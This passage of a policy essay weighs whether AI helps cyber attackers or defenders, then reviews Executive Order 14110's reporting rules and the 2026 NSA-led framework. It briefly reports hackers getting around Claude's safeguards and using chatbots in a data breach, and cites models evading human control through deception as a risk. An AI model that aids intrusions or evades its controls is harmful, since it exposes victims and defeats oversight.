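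This was more consistent with her 2023 position than it seems. She complained then that companies released unsafe technology and left others to deal with the consequences, and she still held that view. SC Media's *Expert says AI could make cybersecurity teams obsolete* reports that she blamed most breaches on bad software rather than brilliant attackers. She thought AI could make breaches uncommon if people built, deployed and governed it securely.

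She writes in Foreign Affairs that software companies are rarely liable for security failures, so selling unsafe products is a rational business choice. This is the weak point in her argument. AI makes repairs cheaper, which should lead to more of them, but a company that doesn't pay for its customers' breaches still has little reason to fix flaws quickly.

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, makes the most developed argument that AI favours defenders. In *Deception and Detection* (2025), he argues that attacking a network depends on creative deception, which AI does poorly, while defending one depends on recognising patterns, which AI does very well. An intruder has to look like a legitimate user and do something the defenders have not seen before. AI models tend to reproduce what was in their training data, and defenders can easily recognise familiar tools.

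He expects AI to help attackers less as their task gets harder, so it would help most with finding a flaw, less with writing an exploit and least with manipulating a system unnoticed. AI also introduces mistakes, which are a serious problem for a spy who must stay hidden. Large organisations also have more data for their defensive AI to analyse. He therefore expects elite state hackers to gain least and small criminals attacking poorly defended targets to gain most. On this view, the officials were right about less skilled criminals, but Wray's larger worry was misplaced.

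In his 2026 essay, Maschmeyer tests the theory on a breach of Mexican government systems. A small group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data, guiding the models with more than 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, hackers using traditional methods had stolen more than 15 times as much from the same government. Maschmeyer concludes that AI did not make the attack more effective. The comparison is weak because the amount stolen depends on what the hackers happened to find, and is a poor measure of how hard the data was to reach.

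Mythos is a more serious problem for the theory. Maschmeyer accepts that AI is good at finding flaws, but he expected it to be less useful for writing exploits, and Mythos does both. His essay, published on 8 April 2026, does not discuss Mythos. He was still making his argument at an MIT seminar that October. The seminar's summary, *Deception and Detection* (2026), points out that the predicted revolution in cyber conflict had not happened.

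His last argument is that AI would help little with deception inside a network that people are actively defending. Sulmeyer suggests that AI might help a great deal with staying hidden, because it could learn to imitate normal activity. Neither view has much direct evidence. The lack of known cases doesn't settle the question, since the most successful spying operations go undiscovered.

### The race to patch

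Even if AI finds every flaw, people still have to fix them. "We suck at patching", Joyce said in September 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Google can repair its software quickly, but many other systems have no support from their makers or nobody on site who can install an update. Joyce warned of something like a West Coast firestorm that would burn down old systems before people built better ones.

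Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has worked on cyber policy in the White House, reports that attackers took about ten months to first exploit a newly disclosed flaw five years ago and three hours by July 2026, while organisations took 243 days on average to patch. The three-hour and 243-day figures measure different things, because the first attack on a flaw may hit only one victim, but slow patching leaves attackers months to find others.

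Healey also explains why deception may matter less than Maschmeyer thinks. In January 2003, a self-spreading program called SQL Slammer scanned more than 90% of the internet in under ten minutes. It could spread without deceiving anyone because so many machines had the same flaw. Ransomware gangs that attack whoever is vulnerable need only a little deception. Healey agrees with Maschmeyer that long spying operations against well-defended targets will remain difficult, but he expects mass attacks on unpatched software to cause more trouble in the near term.

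AI could also favour attackers for longer. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives cost as the first reason. If the best AI is expensive to run, defenders may not be able to afford it across their whole network, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. This weakens Maschmeyer's claim that large organisations benefit most, since a large network provides more data but also costs more to protect.

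CNAS also argues that unreliable AI hurts defenders more than attackers, because many attackers don't care about collateral damage. A defensive system that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network does serious harm, while a ransomware gang whose AI makes a mistake can try another victim. Maschmeyer concludes that unreliability hurts attackers more, because he is thinking of spies, who suffer serious harm if a mistake exposes them. CNAS does not think the outcome is fixed, and recommends directing more AI research towards defence.

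Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Mythos. Before offering the model more widely, it launched Project Glasswing, which let about 40 companies, including Apple and Google, use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic promised to report after 90 days on which flaws the companies had fixed, and Sulmeyer told ChinaTalk that this would be a good test of how urgently they were acting.

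Even after a flaw is fixed, attackers may be able to study the fix, work out the flaw and use it against anyone who has not yet installed the update. Buchanan and Sulmeyer also worried about software that its makers have abandoned and infrastructure that operators may keep running for months or years without a break. A head start for Apple and Google does little to protect the old power-grid computers that Buchanan had mentioned to Klein.

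## How Executive Order 14110 treated cyber risk

Six weeks after Wray told the mWISE conference that criminals were already exploiting AI, President Biden signed an order that required some AI companies to report on their models. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered subjects from hiring and housing to nuclear weapons. Its rules on hacking depended mostly on one definition, which had little to do with the less skilled criminals officials often mentioned.

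### The definition

Section 3(k) defined a "dual-use foundation model". The model must be trained on broad data, such as a large share of the public internet, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It "generally" uses self-supervision, learning by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word, without people labelling each example. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

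Those conditions describe almost any large chatbot. The remaining condition is that the model performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety, or that someone could easily modify it to do so. Ease of modification matters because anyone with a copy of a model can train it a little further, for instance to stop it refusing requests.

The order gave three examples of such a risk. One was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in many targets. The third was evading human control through deception.

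Unlike the weapons example, which concerns who gains from a model, the cyber example concerns what the model can do. A model that could find and exploit flaws automatically would have fitted it, even if only experts could operate the model. A chatbot that only helped petty criminals write fluent phishing messages would not have. The order thus singled out automated discovery and exploitation of flaws, the ability that Joyce had played down six months earlier.

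The difference was probably deliberate, because it appears again in the list of test results that companies had to report. The list mentions lowering the barrier to entry for "non-state actors" in the case of biological weapons, but for hacking it mentions only discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The order contains no explanation for this. A plausible reason is that very few people can make a biological weapon, so each additional person matters a great deal, whereas plenty of people can already send phishing emails or buy ransomware.

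The order introduces its examples with "such as", so a model could also have qualified by posing some other serious risk. Officials could have argued that many new amateur hackers threatened economic security. But the order's mentions of fraud appear among AI's harms to society and in a passage on consumer protection.

A model with the dangerous ability met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards meant to stop customers from using that ability. This was sensible, given that Chinese hackers later got around Claude's safeguards.

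The definition left out some capable hacking tools. Mayhem, the flaw-finding program from 2014, would not have counted because it was not a general-purpose model.

### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intention to. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and explain how they protected the training and the weights from attack. Anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model and could try to remove its safeguards.

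The companies also had to report how their models did in red-team tests, in which people look for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, so a company that had never tested its model for hacking had no results to report. The section did not give Commerce the power to stop a model's release.

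Nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training it, so companies needed a rule they could apply in advance. The order told the Commerce Department to write one, and the order itself set interim thresholds. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Owners of a computing cluster had to report it if the machines were in one data centre, had fast enough connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

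The two numbers fit together. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the training threshold in

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real clusters run more slowly than their theoretical maximum speed. At 40% of that speed, the same training would take about 29 days. A cluster a tenth of the size could finish it in 116 days at full speed. The cluster's owner would not have had to report it, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

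For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. The order set no lower threshold for models trained mainly on computer code. The general threshold of 10²⁶ operations was also too high to cover the chatbots that had prompted the officials' warnings. OpenAI did not publish a figure for GPT-4, but training it probably took about a fifth of that number.

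### Foreign customers and government software

Section 4.2(c) addressed the risk that a foreign hacking group might rent American computers to train its own model. It told Commerce to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report the identity of foreign customers who trained large models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have to pass on the same information. Until Commerce wrote a better test, the rule would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster above the size threshold.

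A related proposal would have made resellers check foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, payments and IP addresses. These rules could have helped the government notice a hostile state or a rich company building a powerful model, but they would not have affected a fraudster, who has no reason to train a model when a subscription costs so little.

The order also tried to use AI for cyber defence. Section 4.3(b) gave the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to complete pilot projects that used AI to find and fix flaws in government software, systems and networks. Defense covered national security systems and Homeland Security covered the rest. Both then had to report which flaws they had found and fixed, and what they had learned.

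### Training compute as a proxy for hacking ability

The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that regulators like to use training compute because they can measure it, developers know it before training starts, and it requires expensive hardware. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model.

Anthropic's Mythos model suggests another reason for a threshold based on size. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* calls the model's potential for hacking unintended. If models can gain this ability as a by-product of general improvement, regulators need some way to pick out models whose developers were not looking for it, and a size threshold can do that.

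De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers can arrange their training to stay under a threshold, and better algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer operations. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training that uses little compute.

A model's hacking ability also depends on how people use it. In AISI's simulated attacks, models got further when they had more computing power to work with. Neither that computing power nor the software that the spies working for China built around Claude counts towards a training threshold.

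Testing what a model can do is more direct, but it has to wait until the model is trained. By then the developer has spent the money on training, and somebody may have stolen the weights. A test also shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model, and hackers with more computing power or better software may get more.

De Mooy proposes a public threshold so that developers know when to expect a review, followed by tests for dangerous abilities and checks for later changes to the model. She compares this with export controls on encryption, for which the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods secret.

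The 2023 order used compute to determine which companies had to report, and the reports included test results. Its weakness was that a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would have fallen outside the interim rule until the Commerce Department changed it. Compute is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, but being below the threshold does not show that a model is harmless.

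### What the government did before the revocation

The government carried out some of these instructions but only proposed rules for others. In January 2024 the White House said that Commerce had begun using the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers. Commerce proposed the cloud rule the same month, and in September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring regular reports on models and computing clusters. It had not finalised either rule when Biden left office.

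CISA carried out Homeland Security's pilot and concluded in July 2024 that AI was more useful for supplementing existing tools for finding flaws than for replacing them. That conclusion was reasonable for the models of the time, but Mythos appeared less than two years later.

Another instruction in the order led to the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which Biden signed in October 2024. It made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body within NIST, the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing before or after release. The institute's tests were to be unclassified and cover cybersecurity, among other risks. The memorandum also told other agencies to develop voluntary classified tests.

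President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. The revocation ended the duty to report and the instruction to write the rules that were still unfinished. Companies could still volunteer their models for testing. NIST had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these did not include all the leading companies or require NIST to publish its findings.

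### The order of June 2026

The Trump administration returned to the subject after Anthropic announced Mythos. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dates from 2 June 2026 and has no compute threshold. It requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are dangerous enough to be "covered frontier models".

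Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps them choose. The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

Under both orders, hacking risk depends on what a model can do, regardless of whether it helps beginners. The orders differ mainly in that the 2023 order required companies to report if they met a published numerical threshold, while the 2026 order makes participation voluntary but does not let companies see the test. The 2026 benchmark also leaves out biological weapons and loss of human control, which the 2023 definition covered.

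The 2026 order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It relies on existing laws against identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud.

The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The White House launched it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July. The programme depends on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that is suing for information about the programme. The law was due to expire on 30 September. In August the Senate voted for a stopgap that would extend it only to 11 December.

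### The argument over "voluntary"

Supporters say the order starts to build something the government needs. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien report that researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, welcome its combination of capability tests, a process for identifying powerful models and closer work with industry. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was pleased that the access period had been cut from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30, which he said would let companies comply without delaying their releases.

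These two arguments are in tension. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the think tank, says that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them, and that longer access would allow better tests. Rosen and O'Brien also report colleagues' concerns that the order has no role for outside evaluators and addresses only hacking. O'Brien wants the NSA to cover models that companies use internally and never release.

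In a post quoted by Breaking Defense, Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that companies can decline the program but not the label. The NSA applies the label using a test that companies can't see or contest.

Koopman is right about the label, but the order attaches no duty to it. The government's later actions are a stronger reason to doubt that the system is voluntary. On 12 June, before the framework existed, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive. Anthropic suspended two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Between those dates, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners.

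The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank is a critic of Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the arrangement de facto licensing, and told Semafor that it looked likely to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

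The law and policy journal Just Security points out that a formal licensing scheme would need a legal basis that the order doesn't claim. But Commerce took Anthropic's models off the market without such a scheme, so a company deciding whether to volunteer still has to consider what may happen if it refuses.

### An unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around the beginning of August 2026 but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer's employees would have limited access to the model.

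The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. It also leaves out the models that a criminal could run without a company watching. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

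Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor reported that companies that had not attended the briefings might not volunteer, because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to. In late August, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

The civilian testers were also providing less information. The AI Safety Institute had by then become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) raised reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to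 a White House office.

Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government in September over the group's request for the framework documents. But the administration declined to produce key documents in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. So outsiders can't check whether the NSA's benchmark measures what a model does alone, what an expert can do with it, or what a beginner can do with it.
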